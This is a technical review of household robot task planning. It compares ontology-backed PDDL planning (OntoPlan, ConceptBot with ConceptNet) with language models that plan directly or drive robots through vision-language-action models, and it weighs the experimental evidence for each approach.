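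Kambhampati and colleagues object to using models this way, calling them "glorified translators". They complain that a planner can solve only the problems its language can express and may take a very long time to solve those. Critics, which are programs that check a plan, are also easier to combine than planners. For a travel plan, an engineer can write one program that checks the budget and another that checks the variety of attractions, without building a planner that handles both. One of the DELTA tasks shows the limit of translation in a home. The user asks for a table set for dinner with "something romantic" on it. A PDDL planner can't search for something romantic, so the model has to choose an object before planning begins.

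They concede, though, that a planner can use orders of magnitude less compute where it applies. That includes much household work, which is a matter of which things go where and which doors and appliances are open or on.

### OntoPlan: one vocabulary for the store and the planner

OntoPlan, which Nam and colleagues published in October 2026, combines the translator approach with an ontology. Its store has three layers. The ontology layer defines the classes and relations. The static layer describes the building, including which rooms connect. The dynamic layer records the objects, their positions and their states, such as whether a lamp is on.

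The PDDL domain matches the ontology one to one in both names and constraints, so an object has the same identifier in query results, goals and plans. When the planner needs the starting state, software fetches it with a SPARQL query and writes the problem file without involving the language model.

Two operations give access to the store. *Ask* runs a read-only query. *Tell* inserts and deletes triples, either because the robot has acted or because someone has reported a new object. After each change, the reasoner works out which derived facts now hold. Part of its job is to track things the robot carries, which depends on a property chain, a rule that joins two relations to make another:

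```
hasHand ∘ holds ⊑ carries
```

When the robot picks up a toothbrush, *tell* adds the fact that the right hand holds the toothbrush and deletes the fact that the toothbrush is in the cabinet. The reasoner then applies two rules: a robot carries whatever its hand holds, and a carried object is wherever its carrier is. It handles objects on top of or inside other objects in the same way. Without such rules, the software would have to update the location of everything on a tray each time the robot moved the tray.

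Some requests restrict the whole plan as well as its result. One user in the test set wants a ball moved from the playroom to the home office, and adds that the robot must never go through a certain door, which is under repair. PDDL has a notation for conditions that must always hold, but Fast Downward doesn't support it. OntoPlan gets round this by adding a violation flag to the domain. The flag starts as false, and every action that breaks the condition, here any move into that doorway, sets it to true. If *G* is the original goal, the planner receives the goal

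*G* ∧ ¬*violated*

A plan that goes through the door even once ends with the flag set, so it can't satisfy the goal. The planner has to find another route or report failure. The user's restriction is therefore binding, provided the language model wrote it down as a condition.

### From request to plan

OntoPlan divides the language model's work among four agents, which are separate calls to the same model with different instructions and a shared memory. In one test, set in a building with 28 rooms and 385 objects, the agents handle a request to cook the chicken from the kitchen refrigerator in the oven and then serve it on the island table.

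The *Flow Orchestrator* classifies the request as a task or a question and selects the next step. It can prompt the user for clarification, but this request is clear enough to pass on.

The *Scene Explorer* looks for the things the request mentions. Its search tool matches words to object categories by similarity of meaning, then narrows the results by room or floor with SPARQL. If a search finds nothing, the tool can widen it and suggest similar categories. A companion tool finds the shortest path between two places. Here the agent records the identifiers it needs (chicken_353, oven_161 and island_table_158) and their locations in the shared memory.

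The *Task Formalizer* turns the request into conditions. The final state is easy to write as (isOntopOf chicken_353 island_table_158), but a robot could achieve that by moving the chicken straight from the refrigerator to the table. The agent must also write a "sometime" condition that requires the chicken to be inside the oven at some point while the oven is closed and switched on. Closing the oven door isn't in the request, so the model supplies that from its general knowledge.

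The *Planning Manager* arranges these conditions into ordered subgoals, cooking first and serving second. Nam and colleagues instruct it not to add steps of its own. It then calls the planning tool, which writes a PDDL problem for the cooking subgoal. To keep the search small, this problem includes only the building map, the robot's state, the objects named in the subgoal, and whatever contains, supports or lies inside those objects. Fast Downward finds the actions, which would include opening the refrigerator, taking the chicken, putting it in the oven, closing the oven and switching it on.

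The tool then simulates those actions and writes their effects to the store with *tell*. The serving subgoal starts from the new state, in which the chicken is behind a closed oven door, so the planner includes a step to open it. When a request has several parts, the tool keeps any finished part of the final goal as a requirement so that later subgoals can't undo it. If the planner fails, the Planning Manager receives the reason and can reorder or rewrite the subgoals.

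OntoPlan succeeded on this task. Nam and colleagues describe it as an instance of LLM-modulo, and the planner's error messages do return to the model, as that framework requires. But in OntoPlan the model generates candidate goals and Fast Downward searches for a plan, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues had the model generate candidate plans and wanted to keep solvers from doing that search. Planner errors can reveal that a goal is impossible, but no separate critic checks whether a possible goal is the one the user meant.

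### The experiment

Nam and colleagues tested OntoPlan in five simulated buildings from a public dataset of scanned interiors, each at three sizes. The smallest scenes have 50 to 121 objects and the largest 954 to 1,269. The team wrote ten requests for each building at each size, 150 in all, and ran OntoPlan, SayPlan and DELTA with the same model, GPT-4o, and the same 16 basic actions. A program executed every plan step by step in a symbolic simulation. A plan succeeded if it ran to the end, achieved the goal and met any conditions along the way.

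| | OntoPlan | SayPlan | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a plan | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Plan ran without error | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Task success | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Tokens per task | 18.1k | 216.0k | 100.6k |

All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned ran without a failed precondition. Its 17 failures came from how the model interpreted instructions, so a better planner would not have fixed any of them. In 13 of them, the model chose the wrong object or place, as when it took "the study" to be a bedroom instead of the home office. In two it left out part of the goal, in one it omitted an instruction to avoid a corridor, and in one it wrote no valid goal.

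The gap between OntoPlan and the other two systems is harder to interpret. DELTA returned no plan for 84 tasks, and in 61 of those its problem file used objects it had never declared, usually rooms, doors or stairs. SayPlan returned no plan for 51 tasks, 44 of them because the model issued an invalid search command, often trying to open up an object as if it were a room. These are serious faults, but a simple check and another attempt might have repaired many of them. Both systems also did far better in the DELTA study, which used the same model and smaller homes. The comparison is good evidence that OntoPlan works in large scenes, but weaker evidence of how much it would outperform a well-maintained rival.

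OntoPlan avoids undeclared objects because software writes its problem files. The shared vocabulary makes this easy, but a database whose column names matched the PDDL predicates could do the same.

Two smaller sets of ten requests tested unclear and impossible requests. One unclear request was to bring "the book I was reading yesterday" from the living room "to my room", in a house with three possible books and four bedrooms. SayPlan and DELTA can't ask questions, and neither reached the user's intended goal in any of the ten unclear cases. OntoPlan reached it in eight when a person answered its questions. When an automatic reply told OntoPlan to make reasonable assumptions instead, it produced eight plans that ran perfectly, but only one did what the user wanted. The planner can't detect this error because a plan to fetch the wrong book is as valid as a plan to fetch the right one.

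OntoPlan asked for clarification on nine of the ten impossible requests. For example, it reported that a building had no laptop on the fourth floor, and it questioned a request to put the refrigerator in the microwave. For the other, "turn on the book", it planned to turn on a lamp. DELTA returned no plan for eight of the ten, a faulty plan for one and a plan for the wrong goal for one. Each set had only ten requests, so these results illustrate behaviour but don't give reliable rates.

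### What the ablations separate, and what they leave together

Nam and colleagues also removed parts of OntoPlan and reran the 150 tasks. In one variant, the model received the whole scene as text instead of searching the store. In the other, the model kept the search tool but wrote the action sequence itself, in one call, from the same conditions and PDDL domain.

| | Task success | Tokens per task, small scenes | Tokens per task, large scenes |
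|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.89 | 17.1k | 19.7k |
| Whole scene in the prompt | 0.87 | 18.1k | 72.7k |
| Model writes the plan | 0.31 | 23.6k | 26.9k |

Searching the store greatly reduced the text given to the model and made no detectable difference to success. The full system solved 13 tasks that the whole-scene variant failed, and failed 10 that the variant solved. On the largest scenes, both solved 84% of tasks. The reduction could still matter for a bigger site, since the full description would eventually exceed the model's input limit.

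Planning made the large difference. The full system solved 87 tasks that the model-written plans failed, and failed one that they solved. However, the variant with model-written plans lost Fast Downward's search, the ordered subgoals, the simulation of each step's effects, and the chance to try again after an error all at once. Nam and colleagues say the drop to 0.31 reflects the whole planning path and can't be attributed to the planner or the shared vocabulary alone. A fairer test of the planner would use LLM-modulo in its original form. The model would draft a plan, a validator such as VAL would report the first broken precondition, and the model would get the same five attempts.

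No variant switches off the OWL reasoning or replaces the store with an ordinary database, so the experiment can't show whether the derived facts helped. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (Ray, Arkin and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial comparison. It describes a system at MIT that keeps a robot's scene graph in a plain graph database, with no OWL reasoner. The language model queries the database in Cypher, a query language for graphs, and then writes a PDDL goal. On an outdoor site about a kilometre across, with 314 objects and 15,944 small patches of ground, GPT-4.1 wrote the correct goal for 56% of instructions and Claude Opus 4.1 for 80%.

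These figures aren't comparable with OntoPlan's 0.89, because the scenes, requests and models differ and Ray and colleagues scored the goal, not the finished plan. The model's errors in their study suggest one use for a reasoner. In their graph, an object belongs to a patch of ground and the patch belongs to a region such as a courtyard, so a query for the bags in the courtyard has to follow both links. Cypher has a short notation for this, but GPT-4.1 didn't use it consistently. In OntoPlan, the reasoner stores the room, floor and building of every object in advance, so the model can look them up directly. An engineer could get the same benefit by precomputing those locations in the plain database or by giving the model a ready-made query, so even a clear gain here would be stronger evidence for derived facts than for OWL.

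The store in Nam and colleagues' experiment also describes the scene completely and correctly from the start. No camera mislabels an object, no cupboard has unknown contents, and every simulated action works. The 149 plans are valid under these conditions, and Nam and colleagues present them as evidence about planning only. A real robot would need perception software to keep the store accurate, and its engineers would have to extend both the ontology and the PDDL domain for each new ability.

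Both ablations used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models read long prompts more reliably, so the whole-scene variant would probably still match the full system on success. They also plan much better, so the 0.31 figure for model-written plans is probably far too low for a late-2026 model.

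## The view that knowledge and planning should be left to the model

When Nam and colleagues let GPT-4o write its own action sequences, it completed 31% of their household tasks. Much of the case for a symbolic planner rests on results like this. Some researchers and several large laboratories expect such results to become outdated. In their view, a capable enough model already knows most of what an ontology would tell it and can work out the steps a planner would find. It may even be able to control a robot directly from camera images, without a symbolic layer. These claims are independent, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

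### Everyday knowledge that nobody had to write down

For a household robot to deal with spills, its ontology needs a definition of a spill, perhaps "a liquid on a surface where it doesn't belong", and then a definition of where liquids do belong. Water in a sink is fine, and so is soup in a bowl, but soup next to the bowl is not. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text that uses the word in all these settings. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* gives the spill as an example of an open-ended concept that a model can detect in an image using common sense and context.

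The same argument applies to danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models can identify hazards such as a box that may be too heavy to lift, or a robot handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. An engineer could write a rule for either hazard, but no list of such rules would be complete. Supporters of this view hope that a model will also cover the cases nobody listed.

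Some facts are too local, or change too often, for a model to learn them in training. Google DeepMind (2025) described a robot that had to sort rubbish by the local recycling rules, which its reasoning model looked up on the web. The local authority keeps those rules up to date for residents in ordinary prose, and nobody has to turn them into triples. But the web doesn't record which cupboard holds the cups in a particular kitchen. Only experiments can show how much of the knowledge a robot needs the model already has.

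### A planning competition with language models in it

The claim about planning has the best evidence. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with symbolic planners on problems designed for planners. Corrêa and Seipp had helped build Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner in the comparison, so the result was unfavorable to their own program.

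They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which research groups test their programs on the same problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, to reduce the chance that a model had met the answers in training. The tasks are far harder than those in most earlier studies of language models. PlanBench, the usual test set, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks that need at most 16 steps. The new set has problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

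Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't call a planner or write a search program. VAL checked every plan. A plan of any length counted if it was valid from the first step to the goal. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain were solved by two of the planners and two of the models. LAMA is the planner usually used as a baseline in earlier studies of language models. The last column gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's results after the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

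| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (paint a floor pattern) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
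| Sokoban (push boxes to targets) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

DecStar, another winner from the 2023 competition, solved 227. Among the older models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the test are less than four months apart. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from 20 to 205 probably came from training GPT-5 specifically to reason. All the models in the table now have successors.

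Childsnack is the domain closest to housework. The planner must make sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies, and serve them at different tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks, while the best symbolic planner, DecStar, solved 31. One likely reason is that a symbolic planner can waste much of its search time on choices that make no difference, such as which of 50 identical slices of bread to use first. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats, and a model that has worked out how to serve one child can do the same for the rest.

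The planners keep a clear lead in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16, and in Sokoban, where Scorpion Maidu solved 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15. Some mistakes in Sokoban can't be undone, because the agent can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. A planner can back out of a dead end with little computation and try another branch, but a model has to write out each attempt. Rovers requires coordinating up to 29 vehicles that share a set of jobs, which may be too much for a model to keep track of in text. These explanations are guesses, since the experiment didn't test why each method succeeded. The two methods are also more complementary than their totals suggest. If each domain had gone to whichever of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu did better on it, they would have solved 279 tasks together.

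### Reasoning or recall

Randomizing the names repeats the test that led Kambhampati and colleagues to conclude that models mostly recalled plans. GPT-4.1 still fits that description, because it solved no tasks with random names. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, dropped from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231.

A model might still recognise a puzzle by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. In one case it identified Sokoban from a grid with pushable objects, although every word in the file was gibberish. Its net loss was seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it didn't. If recall explained its performance, the loss should have been much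 larger in the unrecognised domains.

The disguise still made the problems harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of reasoning for them, and some reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

Planning ability also varies between models of about the same age. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used four sets of PlanBench problems to compare models working alone with a pipeline in which they write PDDL for a planner. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the pipeline, where it scored 100% on three of the sets and more than 90% on the fourth. GPT-5 mini averaged 77% alone and 92% with the pipeline. An engineer who wants to drop the planner therefore has to test the model the robot will use.

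### The price of searching in words

A symbolic planner stores a state as a compact list of facts. To try an action, it looks up a few facts and changes a few, so it can examine a huge number of states on one processor core. A language model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, and it may write tens of thousands of tokens to solve one problem.

The planners in the comparison each ran on a single core and usually finished within seconds when they solved a task. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, over 100 times the memory each planner was allowed. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time even when they solve as many tasks. A robot can run a planner on its own computer, but it would need a network connection to use a model of that size.

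Plan length matters more in robot planning than in benchmarks. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. Such a plan is valid, but a robot arm following it would spend time moving blocks that were already in the right place. Symbolic planners also return wasteful plans when they stop at the first valid one, but some can search for the shortest. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plans.

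### What the models had in front of them

Each prompt in this experiment contained the complete PDDL domain and problem files, which specify every object and relation, the preconditions and effects of every action, the starting state and the goal. It also included two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can take over the planner's search, but not that it could have planned without the PDDL description.

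For the cup in the cupboard, someone or something must still state that cup_3 is inside cupboard_1, that the door is closed, and that *pick* requires an open door. A knowledge graph and a PDDL domain could supply all of this to Gemini 3.1 Pro, as they do for Fast Downward. Replacing Fast Downward with a model would remove one program from a system like OntoPlan but leave its knowledge store unchanged.

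The description may not have to be formal. PlanBench's prompts normally explain the actions and their restrictions in English, and the best models handle those problems well. But the English descriptions are as complete as the PDDL ones, whereas a family kitchen comes with no list of its contents in English or PDDL.

The scores depend on the formal files in another way, because VAL can't check a plan without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. When a planner fails, it normally returns nothing, while a model can return a plan that looks fine but violates a precondition at, say, step 40.

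People who want to leave knowledge and planning to the model argue that a robot without a description of the kitchen can look at the kitchen instead.

### Robots that act from images and words

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. It does this many times as the robot moves, so each command reflects the current images. The model has no identifier such as cup_3 and no written precondition for *pick*. It learned to open a cupboard before reaching inside because the demonstrations in its training data went in that order. No one has to record that the robot is holding a sponge, because the sponge is visible in the images.

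*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's progress with this approach as of July 2026. Told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, walked to the shelves and put it in the bin. One model controlled the whole body. A smaller version runs on the robot itself and adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

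The next version followed in November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with some of the results. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%. Success at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. These are large gains in a few months, but a robot that fails the cup task one time in four is not ready for household use. An ontology would be unlikely to help with that task, since the failures presumably come from moving the cup incorrectly rather than from lacking knowledge of what a cup is.

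Other companies report similar progress. Physical Intelligence, a start-up, sells access to general robot models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms. The model had learned to fold on much smaller hobby-grade robots and had seen no folding demonstrations on the industrial arms. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* adds that on several tasks π0.7 matched the company's models trained only for those tasks. Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person human video.

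General models still need preparation for particular robots and tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that its models greatly reduce the data needed for a new robot or task, but the service it announces is built around customers uploading their own data and fine-tuning on it. Recording what a robot should do therefore replaces some of the work of writing down what it should know.

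### What the laboratories still add

In Google DeepMind's system, a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, works alongside the VLA and handles what the company calls embodied reasoning. It talks to the user, monitors the room, plans the steps of tasks that last several minutes, and passes each step to the VLA. The symbolic systems also separate task planning from movement, but here a language model does the planning.

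*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a setup in which a developer declares the robot's abilities as tools and the model decides when to call each one. The tools can include a VLA, a navigation program, Google Search or any function the developer has written. In one demonstration, the model used the navigation and arm controls of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch someone a bag of popcorn. Spot's navigation software normally relies on a map an operator has recorded beforehand, so such a system can still contain a stored description of the building, even if it has no ontology.

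A tool declaration has a name and parameters, like the first lines of a PDDL action. It usually has no formal preconditions or effects, so the model has to judge from the video whether the call makes sense. Neither Parada nor Hansen and Xu describe an ontology or a symbolic planner in the system. But a function that runs a SPARQL query would count as a tool, so the design allows for advisory use of a knowledge graph, where the model consults it when it chooses to.

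Without a symbolic state, the model must also detect whether a step has worked. OntoPlan writes an action's effects to the store as soon as it has simulated the action. This is safe in simulation, but the store becomes wrong if a real gripper drops the cup. ER 2 judges progress from video instead. Hansen and Xu tested this by having the model sort frames into five bands of task progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did much better at finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. Detecting when a step has finished is probably more useful for choosing the next step than estimating progress.

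Safety follows the same pattern. Parada reports that ER 2 got better at detecting people nearby and stopping the robot, and introduces a test of whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for help when it is unsure. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that, in a later test of hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones, ER 2 resisted 82% and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, resisted 99.5%. That is a big improvement, but a binding rule might have stopped the remaining failures, provided its vocabulary covered the requests. Google DeepMind combines the model with traditional physical safety measures.

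All these reports come from companies that sell or license the models, or from journalists relaying their announcements. They show that robots without a symbolic store can do much more than in 2024, but none compares a robot with and without one, so they don't show what a store would have added.

The factory trial has the most realistic setting. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Apollo 2 robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, which pick loose metal brackets out of bins and place them in the right containers. ER tracks the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moves the arms and hands. The 96% success rate is hard to interpret because, as 凤凰网 points out, Google DeepMind did not report the number of trials, their duration or the line speed. If 96% is the success rate per bracket and errors are independent,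 44% of 20-bracket batches would be free of errors.

The robots also had to pick the brackets in the order the production line needed them. That order depends on which cars the plant is building, so it has to come from a record at the plant. A model could not have learned it in training, and a camera pointed at a bin of brackets would not show it.

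## Does the knowledge base contain facts the model lacks?

A robot's knowledge base can hold local facts, like the Mercedes-Benz bracket order, as well as facts that were almost certainly in every large model's training data, such as that knives are sharp. Experiments that add "knowledge" to a prompt often mix the two, although only the local facts are sure to be missing from the model.

### Five kinds of fact

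*Extracting Semantics* (Dussard and Sarthou, 2026) distinguishes commonsense knowledge (what an arm is), grounded knowledge (whether this robot has arms, and which joints belong to them) and technical knowledge (how far those joints can move). Household planning needs a slightly finer division, because some general knowledge is rare and some local facts are about people rather than things.

| Kind of fact | Example | Could a general model learn it in training? |
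|---|---|---|
| Everyday | A ceramic bowl can break | Yes |
| Specialist | Green hellebore is poisonous | Often, but less reliably for obscure cases |
| Site | cup_3 is in the dishwasher today | No |
| This robot | How wide the gripper opens | Only for a standard robot that nobody has modified |
| Local rules and preferences | The good china never goes in the dishwasher | No, only what people usually want |

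A "no" in the last column means the robot will need an outside source for that fact even if the model improves. That source could be a knowledge graph, but it could also be a camera, a web page, a note in plain English or the user. For everyday facts, the knowledge base adds less as models improve.

### Everyday facts, from the graph or from the model

Robotics researchers once had few sources of everyday knowledge to choose from. *Commonsense knowledge in cognitive robotics* (Töberg, Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 52 papers published between 2012 and 2022. Eight used ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, making it the most popular source. In seven others the researchers entered the knowledge by hand, and only one used a language model, the early model BERT. The systems' knowledge was mostly about objects, especially where to find them. Only eight of the 52 papers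 described systems that could answer any question about physics or the results of an action.

*Exploring Large Language Models as a Source of Common-Sense Knowledge for Robots* (Ocker, Deigmöller and Eggert, 2023) examines whether a model could replace a knowledge base. The researchers represented an action as a pattern with slots for the verb, the agent, the object, the tool, the object's state before and after the action, and the tool's position relative to the object. Twenty people filled in 97 patterns, and the researchers compared their answers with those of several models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named suitable tools better than a baseline built on ConceptNet. They did worse on object states, which is a problem for planning because an action's preconditions and effects describe those states.

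Some of that weakness may come from the human answers used for scoring. For cutting bread, they listed a knife, a fork and a key as tools, and "fresh", "uncut", "whole" and "unsliced" as states of the bread before cutting. A model could lose marks for omitting the key or choosing a different synonym. When the researchers instead had a model write 100 patterns for a kitchen and checked them by hand, they judged all 100 valid. They still called the models "insufficiently reliable" to guide a robot alone, and proposed using them to fill an ontology that a reasoner could then check.

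The most direct comparison between a model's knowledge and ConceptNet's is An and Schubert's 2025 workshop paper, *Large Language Models as a Tool for Mining Object Knowledge*. They had GPT-4 Turbo list the parts and materials of 2,313 common objects and paid online workers to judge a sample. The workers rated about 88% of the materials as likely and 3.5% as unlikely, and mostly couldn't answer for the rest. They rated 80% to 85% of the parts as likely, depending on the prompt. Nearly half of their objections were that a listed part was really a feature, such as the neck opening of a wetsuit.

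An and Schubert then took 20 objects that appeared in both ConceptNet and their own data. The model's lists contained all 14 materials that ConceptNet gave for these objects and, with the more thorough of the two prompts, about 94% of its 36 parts. ConceptNet had only about a quarter of the parts that the model listed. The researchers had to discard 48 objects to find 20 that ConceptNet described at all, and including the discarded objects' parts lowered ConceptNet's share to about 8%. One of the two researchers made these matches alone, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

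ConceptNet's entries are also coarser. It records that a bicycle is made of metal and that a seat is part of a bicycle, but these entries do not specify whether the seat is leather. It also contains errors, such as listing "accent on second syllable" as a part of an umbrella.

According to Dussard and Sarthou, *Extracting Commonsense Knowledge for Robotic Agents from LLMs* (Adamik, Tiddi and Schlobach, 2025) showed that even small models can reliably suggest possible properties for everyday objects. Such a list is a good start for an ontology, but it doesn't establish whether a particular cup is glass or plastic.

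However, a model can know a fact and still fail to use it. Töberg (2024) reports in *Supporting Cognitive Robots in Dynamic Environments Through Commonsense and Large Language Models* that models struggled to write manipulation plans for a complex robot control system despite their background knowledge. A knowledge base can therefore help even when the model already knows a fact, by supplying it at the right moment. This possibility makes the best-known test of ConceptNet in robot planning harder to interpret.

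### How ConceptBot puts ConceptNet into a plan

*ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for picking up and placing objects. Given a request and a camera image, the planner looks up both the objects and the words of the request in ConceptNet.

A vision program names the objects in view. For each one, the software fetches up to 100 ConceptNet triples with relations such as IsA, MadeOf, UsedFor and RelatedTo. Many of these are useless for the task, so it filters them by meaning. A text-embedding model turns each triple, and each property of interest, into a vector, a long list of numbers. The properties are "fragile", "hold liquid", "dangerous", "safe", "deformable", "stable" and "poisonous". The software keeps a triple *r* if its vector points in nearly the same direction as that of some property *p*, measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

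(*v*ᵣ · *v*ₚ) / (‖*v*ᵣ‖ ‖*v*ₚ‖) > 0.75

Leanza and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 by trial. When they compared ConceptNet's entries for "apple" with the word "hungry", "adam eve" scored 0.74, "red fruit" 0.76 and "eating" 0.81, so the threshold only just separates "adam eve" from "red fruit". For the jack bean, a poisonous plant, they compared the entries with "dangerous", and "toxic" scored 0.79. A threshold of 0.80 would have removed "toxic", the one fact that mattered. In their trials, about 35 triples passed at 0.70, 20 at 0.75 and three at 0.80.

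The score measures closeness of topic, not truth, so a triple linking a plant to "harmless" might well score as close to "dangerous" too. The surviving triples are also vague. ConceptNet records only that the jack bean is RelatedTo toxic, so the language model has to use its own knowledge to work out that the plant is poisonous rather than, say, a remedy for poison.

The model next receives the list of objects with the filtered triples and fills in a form for each object. It marks a knife, for example, as dangerous but not fragile or deformable. If the user wants extra care, the model instead gives each object and each risky pair a risk score from 1 to 5. An aluminium tray with a microwave oven scores 5. When ConceptNet has too little on an object, the software can search Wikipedia, but the user has to pick the right page.

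A similar step interprets the request. For "I would like a hollandaise sauce", ConceptNet links the sauce to butter, egg and lemon, and the model writes instructions to put those three in a bowl. The instructions don't use the jar of mustard that is also on the table.

Finally, the planner chooses one action at a time. It asks the model for the next action five times and scores each proposed action by its share of the five answers. It multiplies this by an affordance score, which combines the vision program's confidence, how easily the object fits the gripper, and a penalty if the object is fragile or dangerous:

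*S*(action) = *S*(model) × *S*(affordance)

Suppose three of the model's five answers put a glass bottle into a ceramic bowl and two put it in front of the bowl, giving scores of 0.6 and 0.4. If the fragility penalty halves the first score to 0.3, the bottle goes in front. But the penalty can change the choice only if the five answers differ, and Leanza and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero, so the answers should usually be the same. Most of ConceptNet's influence must therefore come through the prompt, as information the model can ignore.

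A model can fail even when it has the relevant fact. In one test, the user wanted only items made entirely of paper in the paper bin. The model correctly recorded that transfer paper also contains plastic and wax, but still put it in the paper bin.

### The same planner without the graph

Leanza and colleagues compared ConceptBot with SayCan, an earlier Google planner that multiplies a language model's preference for an action by the estimated probability that the robot can do it. They ran both with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, and ran ConceptBot again without ConceptNet's triples. They repeated each request ten times and counted the correct plans.

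| Type of request | Requests | SayCan | ConceptBot without the graph | ConceptBot with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, unambiguous ("Bring me a lime soda and a bag of chips") | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Explicit, ambiguous ("Bring me a fruit") | 10 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit ("I got the plate dirty!") | 10 | 31% | 64% | 87% |
| Risk-aware ("Heat my food in the microwave") | 8 | 15% | 58% | 76% |
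| Sorting by material | 7 | 20% | 51% | 70% |
| Sorting by toxicity | 5 | 36% | 56% | 86% |

The ConceptBot paper's main comparison, with SayCan, overstates how much the knowledge graph, ConceptNet, contributed. ConceptBot beat SayCan by 61 percentage points on risk-aware requests, but 43 of those points remained without ConceptNet. They came from the rest of the design, which makes the model describe each object and interpret the request before it acts. Toxicity is the only category in which ConceptNet contributed more than the rest of the design, 30 points compared with 20.

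Where the user named the objects, or gave a fairly clear hint, the graph added nothing because the planner was already perfect. In the other four categories it added 18 to 30 points, which is a substantial gain for a free public resource and a filter. (The paper's text and its table disagree about some versions of ConceptBot that run only one module, but not about these gains.)

It is harder to tell whether GPT-4o-mini lacked the facts. It surely knew what goes into hollandaise sauce, and a planner told about butter, egg and lemon may do better because those facts are in its prompt. Leanza and colleagues did not run the test that would separate the two explanations, which is to have the model write its own triples about each object and put those in the prompt instead of ConceptNet's.

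For the material and toxicity requests, the researchers chose objects that ConceptNet contains so they could measure the benefit of the extra context. This is a reasonable way to find out how much a fact helps when ConceptNet has it, but it overstates how much ConceptNet would help in a real garden, where it will lack many of the plants. The researchers mention the gladiolus as a likely gap. They also picked some objects, such as wax-coated cheese paper, because they would mislead an ordinary planner.

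The toxicity result also comes from five requests. The gap between 56% and 86% is 15 plans out of 50 runs, and a couple of requests that GPT-4o-mini always got wrong without the graph could account for most of it. One of the five requests, as printed, is to sort plants "according to the material", which is presumably a copying error.

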